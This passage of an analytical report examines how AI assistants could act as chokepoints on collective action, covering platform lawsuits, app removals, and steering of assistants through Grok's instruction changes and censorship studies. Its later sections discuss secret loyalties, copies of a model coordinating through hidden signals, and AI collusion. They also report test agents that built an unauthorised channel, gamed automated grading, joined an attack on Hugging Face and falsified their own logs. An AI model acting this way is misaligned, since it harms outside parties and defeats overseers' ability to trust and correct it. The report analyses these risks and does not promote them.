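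In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. When somebody asks it to find a kettle on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its shop. Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a short line of text. Perplexity could have used this line to disclose the agent, which would have let Amazon block it, but chose not to.

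Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its AI browser, Comet, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, District Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She accepted that Comet had the customers' permission, but thought it probably needed Amazon's as well. An appeals court paused the order during Perplexity's appeal.

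On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. Judge Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that a person "accesses" a computer by entering it, and that the customer's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The court treated the assistant as a tool, so it was the customer who entered Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers into accomplices to a crime.

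The court limited its ruling to the word "access" in this law and the facts before it. It left open whether a company might control its assistant so closely that the company itself entered the shop's computers. That question could matter a great deal for newer agents. Comet runs on the customer's machine, but OpenAI's dots run in OpenAI's data centres, so when a dot visits a shop, the request comes from OpenAI. A judge could accept the whole Perplexity ruling and still decide that OpenAI had accessed the site.

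Agents that send messages may also be in a weaker legal position than agents that shop. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power had sent messages to its users' friends through Facebook and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in the Perplexity case said the facts were different, but they did not overrule the earlier decision. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the new ruling but notes that some people had hoped it would clearly reverse the old one. The tenant wants her assistant to do something similar to what Power did, which is to reach people on a network that somebody else owns.

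The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead of Perplexity. In his view, people may face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if websites can enforce any condition they like, but websites also need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks.

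Amazon asked for a new hearing before eleven of the court's judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that a customer may say only "order paper towels", and that Perplexity's software then chooses the shop, logs in and clicks through to the purchase. Amazon said that such a customer never chose to visit Amazon. Amazon was trying to make Perplexity legally responsible, but its argument also describes the power an intermediary gains when people tell it what they want and leave the rest to it.

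The case has continued since then.

- On 10 September the appeals court turned down Amazon's latest request and left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.
- By 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop. It had also amended its complaint to say that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.
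- At a hearing on 20 November the district judge suggested that at least one of the new claims, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.
- By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

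Amazon blocked Muse after losing in the appeals court. A company that can recognise an agent can block it without a court order. It needs the law mainly against agents it can't tell apart from customers.

### Whether platforms have to fight agents

*Superplatforms Have to Attack AI Agents* (2025), a position paper by Lin and colleagues, argues that these conflicts follow from how large platforms make money. A platform that brings many services together earns its income by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. An agent can reduce that income by fetching what its user wants without her looking at the adverts. If people also get used to asking the agent first, the platform loses its position as the place where they start. The paper concludes that platforms will therefore have to restrict or attack agents. Lin and colleagues say they are forecasting this, not recommending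 it.

The forecast fits the three cases quite well. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit, and it has its own shopping agents. Ribera said Meta seemed to be using WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out the others. About three months after the Commission ordered Meta to readmit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp, Amazon blocked Meta's own agent.

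Platforms don't always have to shut assistants out, though. Walmart and Target connected their shops to assistants, presumably because they expected the extra sales to outweigh the loss of control. Meta was willing to admit competitors for a fee, and a lower fee might have suited both sides. Platforms also have reasons other than advertising to be cautious. Amazon told the appeals court that Comet might pick a poor price or delivery option and create security risks. The judges found this evidence weak, but they were deciding only whether it justified an emergency order.

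Pattison and co-authors (2026) take the user's side and argue that people should be entitled to delegate. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is partly similar, since it treats the assistant's visit as the customer's own, but the court relied on the wording of one law and expressly declined to set rules for AI agents in general. An entitlement would also have to take account of the people whom agents contact. If the tenant's agent may write to forty neighbours on a network whose owner objects, a fraudster will claim the same right for an agent that writes to forty thousand strangers. There would need to be a rule that lets the network's owner refuse the fraudster's agent but not the tenant's, and Google's certification scheme is an early attempt at one.

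The chokepoint argument depends partly on who benefits when platforms admit rival assistants. If Google and Meta can keep other assistants out, the same company may own both the phone or messenger and the only assistant that works properly on it. Users who distrust that assistant then have no good alternative. If regulators require the companies to admit rivals, users can leave more easily, and Google loses some of its hold over them. But the rival assistants can then read and send messages that they couldn't before, and OpenAI, which already has the most users, would probably gain most of this new access.

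So the same measures weaken the premise that people can't replace their assistants but strengthen the premise that people delegate a great deal to them. Which effect is larger depends on how people respond. If Android users in Europe spread their mail, calendar and messages among several assistants, no single company would gain much power over a group. If most of them hand everything to one assistant, its provider will become a new gatekeeper with far more information about what they want than the old one had.

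Letting outside assistants onto a platform also doesn't remove the platform owner's power to shut them out. If an outside assistant sent an invitation from an Android phone, the assistant's maker could stop it, and so could Google, by suspending the assistant. Only the maker would be sure to know what the invitation said, because its assistant would have been asked to write it.

### Apps that helped people organise

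None of these disputes was about politics. The closest political precedents come from app stores, where one company decides what people can install on millions of phones.

In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app on which people in Hong Kong marked the positions of the police during that year's protests. A Chinese state newspaper had just attacked Apple for allowing it. Apple said people had used the app to target police officers. The map's website continued to work, even on iPhones.

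On 17 September 2021, the first of three days of voting for Russia's parliament, Apple and Google removed an app made by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. The app was part of a campaign called Smart Voting, which named the candidate in each district who had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Voters who opposed the government disagreed about almost everything else and would have split their votes without a shared recommendation, so Smart Voting gave them a focal point in Schelling's sense.

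The app ICEBlock let people in the United States report sightings of immigration officers to other users within five miles. Apple, citing the risk to officers' safety, removed it from the App Store in October 2025 after the Justice Department demanded its removal. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, but new users could no longer get it, and the developer had made no version for other phones.

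Newspapers reported all three removals almost at once, and the developers protested in public. This kind of exclusion is easy to notice, unlike WeChat's silent filtering of messages, so these cases don't support the premise that nobody would notice. They do show that governments can get what they want from an intermediary without secrecy if the timing is right. People who followed the Russian election knew the app was gone, but voting ended two days later.

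The damage from removing an app depends on what the app was for. Smart Voting's recommendations were a list of names that people could copy into any message or post, and Navalny's team spread them through other channels. But the messenger Telegram shut down the campaign's chatbot during the vote, so two routes closed within about a day of each other. A live map is harder to replace because it is useful only while enough people keep adding to it. If newcomers can't install it, it will slowly lose its value, even though it still works for existing users.

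These removals are better evidence of who has the power to exclude than of how much exclusion achieves, because nobody has measured whether they changed the outcome of a protest or an election. In each case, people had other ways to exchange the same information, and the publicity may have brought the campaigns some new supporters.

A government that objects to a map of police patrols can have it removed from an app store without affecting anything else on the phone. If people asked ChatGPT for the same information, removing ChatGPT would anger millions who use it for homework and recipes. That gives a popular assistant some protection that HKmap.live never had, but it also gives the government a reason to leave the assistant in the store and press its maker to have it refuse certain requests.

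### Losing the model underneath

Companies whose assistants run on another company's model can be shut out too. Windsurf, which makes a programming assistant, built much of its product on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access with less than five days' notice. News reports had said that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

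Windsurf had paid for the access and wanted to buy more. It bought some capacity from cloud companies that also host Claude, let users connect with their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The planned sale to OpenAI fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf then regained its access in July.

The episode shows that a model's maker can disable part of somebody else's product in less than a week for purely commercial reasons. Windsurf's customers found replacements quickly because they were programmers, their files were on their own computers, and they could choose a different model from a menu. An assistant's maker can also close one person's account, and that person may have no easy way to switch. The tenant would know immediately that her assistant's maker had shut her out, but she would also lose her neighbours' replies and the half-finished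 booking, so she might be unable to tell forty people by Thursday where to meet.

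## Control: who or what could steer an assistant used by millions

Steering an assistant is harder to notice than closing an account or cutting off a model, because people keep using the assistant while its behaviour changes. The fifth premise of the chokepoint argument is that one AI could come to steer the assistants of millions of people, either because it is misaligned or because it has a secret loyalty. People can already steer assistants without such an AI. The company that runs an assistant steers it every day, a government can give that company orders, and an employee can act without the company's knowledge.

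Any of them could steer the assistant by changing the model's training, the assistant's standing instructions, the list of tools its agents may use, or the ranking of what users see. Retraining a model takes time, but a company can rewrite standing instructions in minutes, because they are only text.

| Controller | What it could change | Who else would have to cooperate | What record would remain |
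|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Training, instructions, tools and ranking | Engineers, reviewers and managers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist | Old instructions, training data and internal messages, all in the company's hands |
| A government | Whatever the company can change, but only through the company | The company's managers and some of its staff; in some countries, a court | A law, an order or a judgment, unless secrecy rules cover it |
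| An insider | Instructions most easily; training only with wide access | Perhaps nobody, if one person can get around the review process | An entry in the company's log of changes |
| A misaligned model | Its own answers and actions; anything else only with access that people gave it or it took | Nobody knowingly, though people have to keep running it | Conversations and logs, if the model has not altered them |

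The tenant could see almost none of these records. If she suspected that someone had tampered with her assistant, she would usually have to ask the company that ran it.

### The company

Some of the best-documented examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose assistant Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a different change, a code update that had mistakenly brought back some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off.

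On either account, the change came from xAI and altered Grok's answers to everyone on X at once. It also had effects the company evidently did not want. A company that wanted its assistant to discourage one kind of meeting but otherwise behave normally would need much finer control than xAI showed that week.

A company can also steer an assistant without changing its published instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok at first named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X. In tests in April 2025 it no longer did, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. A routine update could also have caused the change by accident, and outsiders could not tell whether it was deliberate. The xAI co-founder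 Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about these other controls.

The main obstacle for a company's leaders is that they need staff to write the change and usually to review it, and any of those staff may refuse or leak it. Hadshar told Qureshi that projects such as running Amazon or launching a coup have always needed many people's cooperation, which limits how abhorrent they can be. She expects that limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work. At an AI company, AI agents would then write and review changes to the company's own assistant, leaving few people who could object.

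### A government

A government that dislikes an assistant's answers can block them. eWeek reports that in July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content in Turkey, and the authorities opened a criminal investigation, after Grok had apparently insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the country's founder. People in Turkey could know about the restriction, as with any blocked website. It limited what they could read but did not make Grok serve the government.

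China's regulators tell companies how their assistants should behave. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical standard issued in February 2024 by the standards committee TC260, has companies test their models on two lists of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second. The second limit may matter as much as the first because it pushes companies to build assistants that block certain subjects but otherwise work well.

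Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign language models (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. DeepSeek refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused very few.

Omissions are harder for users to notice than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looked for omissions in DeepSeek's model, using 646 politically sensitive prompts. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the study could compare the two. The answer often left out or reworded sensitive material that appeared in the reasoning. The missing material included references to government accountability and to civic mobilisation, the subject of the chokepoint argument. Someone who read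 only the answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

These studies are the best evidence that an outside authority can shape the answers many competing assistants give. They do not show whether companies are obeying orders, guessing what officials want, or training their models on text that had already been censored. The studies also tested only how models answer questions, not whether an agent would fail to deliver an invitation.

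Democratic governments have softer means, such as purchasing rules. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to models that agencies buy, but a company may find it simpler to train one model for both the government and the public.

### An insider

In February 2025, Grok users, who could read its standing instructions, noticed a new line telling it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and said that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was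 working as it should.

Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody again changed Grok's instructions, to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. A New York Times reporter documented the pattern the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted somebody had bypassed its review process for such changes.

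The May change added something bizarre to Grok's answers, so anyone who read them could see something was wrong. The February change left something out, and people caught it because they could read Grok's instructions. If xAI had kept those instructions secret, a user would have seen an answer about misinformation on X that didn't mention Musk, and might not have suspected anything. Grok also answers in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies, while the tenant's conversation with her assistant is private.

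After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In the first published version, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, according to Newsday. Publication makes it harder for an insider to tamper with the instructions if the published text is the one xAI actually uses, but it doesn't protect against changes made in training.

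In these cases, xAI's own statements are the only evidence that employees, rather than the company, were responsible, and xAI never named the employees. The Decoder notes that Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa, and treats the unauthorised changes as part of a pattern of steering Grok towards his views. Babuschkin's denial concerned the February case. An outsider can establish that an assistant's behaviour changed, but needs the company's records to learn who changed it and on whose orders.

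### Secret loyalties

An insider who could influence training might build in a loyalty more durable than a line in the instructions, which somebody can delete. *AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how the head of an AI project could have a model trained to appear loyal to its users, or to the state, while secretly serving him. In the paper's main example, the army deploys robots that have passed every security test, and the robots then carry out a coup.

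They also explain how such a loyalty might spread. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If a secretly loyal model did much of that work, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the person it served would not have to repeat the original tampering. Fewer people would be doing the research, so fewer would have to cooperate. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control everything.

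A loyal assistant would have an easier task than a loyal army, because it would only have to handle certain conversations slightly worse. But it would have to recognise those conversations. A model that favours a company's chief executive could easily recognise a petition that named him. If a tenants' meeting threatened a landlord who was his business partner, the model would have much more trouble recognising that the meeting mattered to him, unless someone gave it that information after training.

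Nobody has publicly reported finding a secret loyalty in an assistant that people use. Companies and outside researchers can audit models for hidden aims. Hadshar told Qureshi that such audits help but address a narrow part of the problem. She added that measures against one kind of power grab could make it more likely that somebody else seizes power, without reducing the total risk. For instance, an audit that stopped a company's chief executive from seizing power might make it easier for a head of state to do so.

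A model can also defer to its owner without anyone having planned it. When people asked xAI's Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), treats this as a fault, and the company changed Grok's instructions to correct it.

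### The model itself

A misaligned model starts with less power than any of the human controllers. It can affect its own answers and the actions it takes for users, but it can't rewrite its instructions, retrain itself or read other people's conversations unless somebody gives it access or it breaks in. The company can also replace it, and does so every few months for ordinary reasons.

A model with an aim of its own could steer users without anyone's help. Every other controller has to change the assistant in some way, and the change can leave a record of who made it. If the model acquired an unwanted aim in training, the company's log of changes would show only a normal training run. The remaining evidence would be the model's behaviour, spread over an enormous number of private conversations.

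ChatGPT's conversations run separately, though people sometimes speak as if a single mind were holding them all. Two neighbours who use it may be talking to copies of one model, meaning the same parameters running twice. The copies have the same knowledge, habits and aims, if they have any aims. But the copy in one conversation receives no information about the other conversation, including whether it exists. An assistant may store information from earlier conversations, but that memory is normally limited to one user's account.

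The copies could still act alike in many ways without communicating. If the model were disposed to play down calls for limits on AI, every copy would do so in every conversation on the subject, in all countries on the same day. The copies could also rely on one another. A copy can predict what the others will do by asking itself what it would do in their place, and it will usually be right, whereas Schelling's strangers in New York had to guess where another person would go.

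This would be enough for crude interference. If each copy dropped one acceptance in five, about a fifth of the acceptances that passed through the model would disappear. More selective interference requires information that a lone copy lacks. In Granovetter's square, the riot depends on the person with threshold 1, but the copy that serves that person has no way to detect this. It also can't detect how many neighbours other copies have already discouraged. If one copy is caught, the others continue as before because they receive no information about it.

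The copies would need a channel between them to target people, share out work or change plans. A company already has one, since its servers handle all the conversations. Agents might find one in their ordinary work. For example, when the tenant's assistant writes an invitation and another copy summarises it for flat 14, the first could in principle word the invitation to signal that the second should play it down.

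### What happened when copies found a channel

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode for METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave.

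Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error, and wanted to trick the automatic marking into passing them. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the marking worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

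The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But agents also duplicated work and quarrelled, and at least one judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

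Copies that shared only dispositions thus became much more like an organisation once they could write to each other. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the main model was an internal one and that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. So the cooperation extended beyond copies of one model, though both models came from the same company.

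The agents in the test could cooperate more easily than ordinary assistants can, because they worked for days, had their own computers, and nearly all had the same goal. A ChatGPT conversation about cold radiators may last two minutes, and it ends when the user closes it. OpenAI's dots are closer to the agents in the test because they can keep working after their users leave. But different users' dots have different tasks, so they have less reason to cooperate.

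People did find out, in great detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained false entries. The falsifications they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed less obvious ones.

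The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic marking and, according to Greenblatt, only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Because they were hardly hiding from investigators, their conspiracy was easier to piece together than one among agents that tried to hide would be. The inquiry also depended on OpenAI, which chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

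### Whether rival AIs would join forces

An AI that controlled ChatGPT would still have to deal with people who use Gemini or Claude. It could try to take over those assistants too, or ally with whatever AIs controlled them. People who study AI risk disagree about how likely such an alliance is.

On the hopeful view, two AIs that became misaligned with people at separate companies would probably have different aims, so they would be misaligned with each other too. People could then set them against each other, for instance by having each check the other's work and rewarding the one that reported a plot.

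The pessimists answer that rivals often combine against somebody weaker, as colonial powers did when they divided up territory whose inhabitants they had barely consulted. In one version of their argument, very capable AIs would tend to reason in similar ways, so each could predict what the others would decide, and they could keep a bargain they had never discussed. In another, AIs might be able to establish trust by inspecting each other's code, or by building a successor that pursued a mixture of all their aims and guaranteed each of them a share. People who could not read the successor's aims could not safely join the bargain. A simpler version needs no new technology. The AIs could exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes a person to read one, so they would settle terms among themselves before people could join the negotiation.

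The colonial example also supports the other side. Colonial powers fought each other constantly, and some of the peoples they encountered fared much better than others, partly because of whom they chose as allies. The main reply, though, is that a single informer can expose a plot. An AI that sided with people could ask for something in return, and people can back their promises with contracts and courts. AIs planning to break the law couldn't use courts to enforce their promises to each other. The AI might not ask for much, because an AI that gets most of what it wants from a small amount of resources has little reason to gamble on getting more. A few people with enough authority could make the offer without the rest of humanity agreeing to it.

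The pessimists doubt each step. People might never make a credible offer, even if it would be sensible to make one. If the AIs were much more capable than the people judging them, those people might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth, or whether the remedy it proposed would leave them in charge. The plotters might also avoid relying on promises by making sure that each kept some power over the others.

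Much of this dispute is about future AIs. Nobody has shown that present models can keep an unspoken bargain with a rival company's model or verify its aims. The Hugging Face incident supports the pessimists on one point, since agents that found each other cooperated readily, even when this put their own tasks at risk. But they had the same maker and the same goal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how models from rival companies would act.

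An informer would also need evidence to report. Gemini has no access to what happens inside ChatGPT. If ChatGPT never sent the tenant's invitation, the Gemini user in flat 14 would receive nothing, and her assistant would have no sign that anything was wrong. It could expose the plot only if the plotters had approached it or it had other evidence, such as a neighbour's message mentioning an invitation that never came.

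An AI also probably would not need allies to stop a small movement. Suppose every signal in the tenant's block passes through an assistant, and one AI directs the assistants that carry 46% of the signals (ChatGPT's share of users in May 2026) and hides a fifth of what they carry. In the simple model of hidden participation, a block with two committed households would then have about fifteen of its forty households taking part, instead of all forty. If all the other assistants hid a fifth too, about eight would take part, so the first AI alone would cause most of the drop.

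Allies would make discovery more likely. If four other AIs each had a 90% chance of keeping the secret, and their choices were independent, the chance that all four kept it would be about 66%. But models from different companies resemble each other, so their choices might not be independent, and they could all keep quiet or all talk. An AI that already ran the largest assistant would gain seven households it was missing by adding four accomplices, but any of the four could reveal the secret.

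## Selective interference: how an intermediary can hinder without refusing

According to the sixth premise of the chokepoint argument, a company or an AI that controlled the tenant's assistant could hinder the meeting without having the assistant refuse to help. Selective interference, which hinders part of the work while the rest runs normally, would be enough.

Under selective interference, an assistant accepts a task, does most of it properly and does one part badly, so the user may not notice. If a tenant asks her assistant to invite the neighbours to a meeting about the heating and it refuses, she knows at once and can write to them herself. If the whole service shuts down, everybody knows. Persuasion differs from selective interference because it changes what people want. A neighbour whose assistant has persuaded him that the heating is good enough no longer wants a meeting, while a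 neighbour whose invitation came late wanted to go but missed it. The two overlap when an assistant discourages its user from the task it is supposed to be helping with.

| Kind of interference | What it could mean for the tenants | An ordinary fault that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a result out | The list of neighbours with cold radiators lacks flat 14 | The assistant searched for the wrong words |
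| Ranking it low | The local tenants' union appears below nine heating engineers | The engineers' pages match the question better |
| Softening a draft | "Come and decide whether to withhold the rent" becomes "come and share your experiences" | The assistant is being polite |
| Summarising misleadingly | A neighbour reads "update on heating repairs" and assumes that someone is fixing the boiler | A short summary loses detail |
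| Delaying | The invitation reaches half the block on Thursday afternoon | The mail server is slow |
| Proposing unsuitable times | The meeting falls on an evening when the keenest households are away | Their calendars are out of date |
| Failing a payment | The deposit for the room doesn't go through | The bank rejects the card |
| Discouraging the user | The tenant reads that such meetings rarely achieve much | The assistant is being realistic |

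Researchers have measured close relatives of most of these, usually because they were interested in elections, writing or shopping.

### Leaving a result out or ranking it low

The best-known experiments on ranking, published in 2015 by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, are about search engines, not AI assistants. Participants read short biographies of political candidates, researched them with a search engine whose results favoured one side, and then said whom they would vote for. AcaWiki's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* describes how the experiments began in a San Diego laboratory with an Australian election, were repeated online across the United States, and ended with voters in India during a real campaign. *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) summarises the result as a shift of 20% or more in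 the preferences of undecided voters, and as much as 80% in some groups.

These percentages are easy to misread. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later study of video order on YouTube, defines the measure as the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If 100 people start out evenly split, a shift of 39% raises that candidate's support from 50 people to about 70, so about 20 people have changed their minds. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig contrasts the 20% in the 2015 paper's abstract with the 80% that Epstein has quoted in articles and interviews.

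The effect has held up when Epstein and his colleagues tested it again. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported a shift of 39.0% in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, close to the 37.1% in an earlier experiment. Alerting people to the bias reduced the shift. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested the effect on topics other than elections, with 1,137 Americans. Epstein took part in both studies, so they are weaker confirmation than a repeat by researchers with no stake in the result.

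The Americans in these experiments knew little about Australian politicians, and the search engine was almost their only source. The tenant knows that her radiators are cold whatever a search engine shows her. But she may know as little about tenants' unions as they did about the politicians, and the order of the results could affect whether she thinks joining one is worthwhile.

A user may never see her search results, because her assistant reads them for her. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents choose from a page of products. The researchers built a mock online shop, showed agents eight products at a time, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, with 500 arrangements for each of eight kinds of product. The three models they studied in detail all preferred the top row. They estimated that Claude Sonnet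 4 would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if the same product were in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

Labels also affected what agents chose. When the shop marked a product "Overall Pick", an agent that would otherwise choose it 10% of the time chose it 20% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. A platform could therefore steer an agent without tampering with it, by changing the order or labels of what it reads.

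A second experiment with agents found much less of this. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants and building contractors, write to the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, although both had favoured certain positions in the mock shop. In the simulated market, agents chose among three businesses and could question them first, whereas in the shop they chose among eight products after a single view. Agents that ask questions before choosing may be harder to steer by ranking alone.

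Agents also leave out options without any tampering. In the mock shop, some brands of stapler never sold. In the simulated market, most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however long the list was. Purchases also got worse when the list grew from three results to a hundred, with the benefit to customers falling by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. A tenant whose agent contacts three of twelve halls has no reason to suspect tampering, since agents commonly behave that way.

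### Softening a draft

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had given it hidden instructions to argue for one side.

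People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society, and a critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On average, participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without using a suggestion and accepted only about 12% whole. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, so the assistant changed people's opinions much less than it changed their writing.

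Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who worked on the earlier experiment) and others later tested more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Their preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not protect them. Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already get autocomplete suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

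In all these experiments, the researchers had chosen an opinion and built an assistant to push it. Someone could also weaken an invitation by making it less forceful, without changing the writer's opinion. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how ordinary assistants affect the force of a text. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which.

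The AI versions made writers seem less angry (by 3.7 points on a 100-point scale) but more confident (by 7.8) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5). An ordinary assistant would therefore probably make the tenant's letter calmer without weakening it. Anger may still help bring people to a meeting, though, and the researchers say such changes in tone could weaken mobilisation around real grievances.

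The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. For deliberate interference, this matters more than the direction of the changes, because it suggests that many people would send a softened draft unedited. But these writers were taking part in a paid survey, and a tenant with a cold flat has more reason to read her own invitation carefully.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI can make the opinions people express less extreme. In the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Among those who let an AI write much of the text, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral. But only about half of the 55 people with access to the AI chose to use it that heavily, and they may have cared less about the question from the start.

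The researchers' comparison of edits is firmer evidence. They took student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. The models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. The corrected version added that it would be ready once the cars could be introduced efficiently, which turned an objection into conditional support. A tenants' letter could lose its demand in the same way.

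### Misleading summaries and late messages

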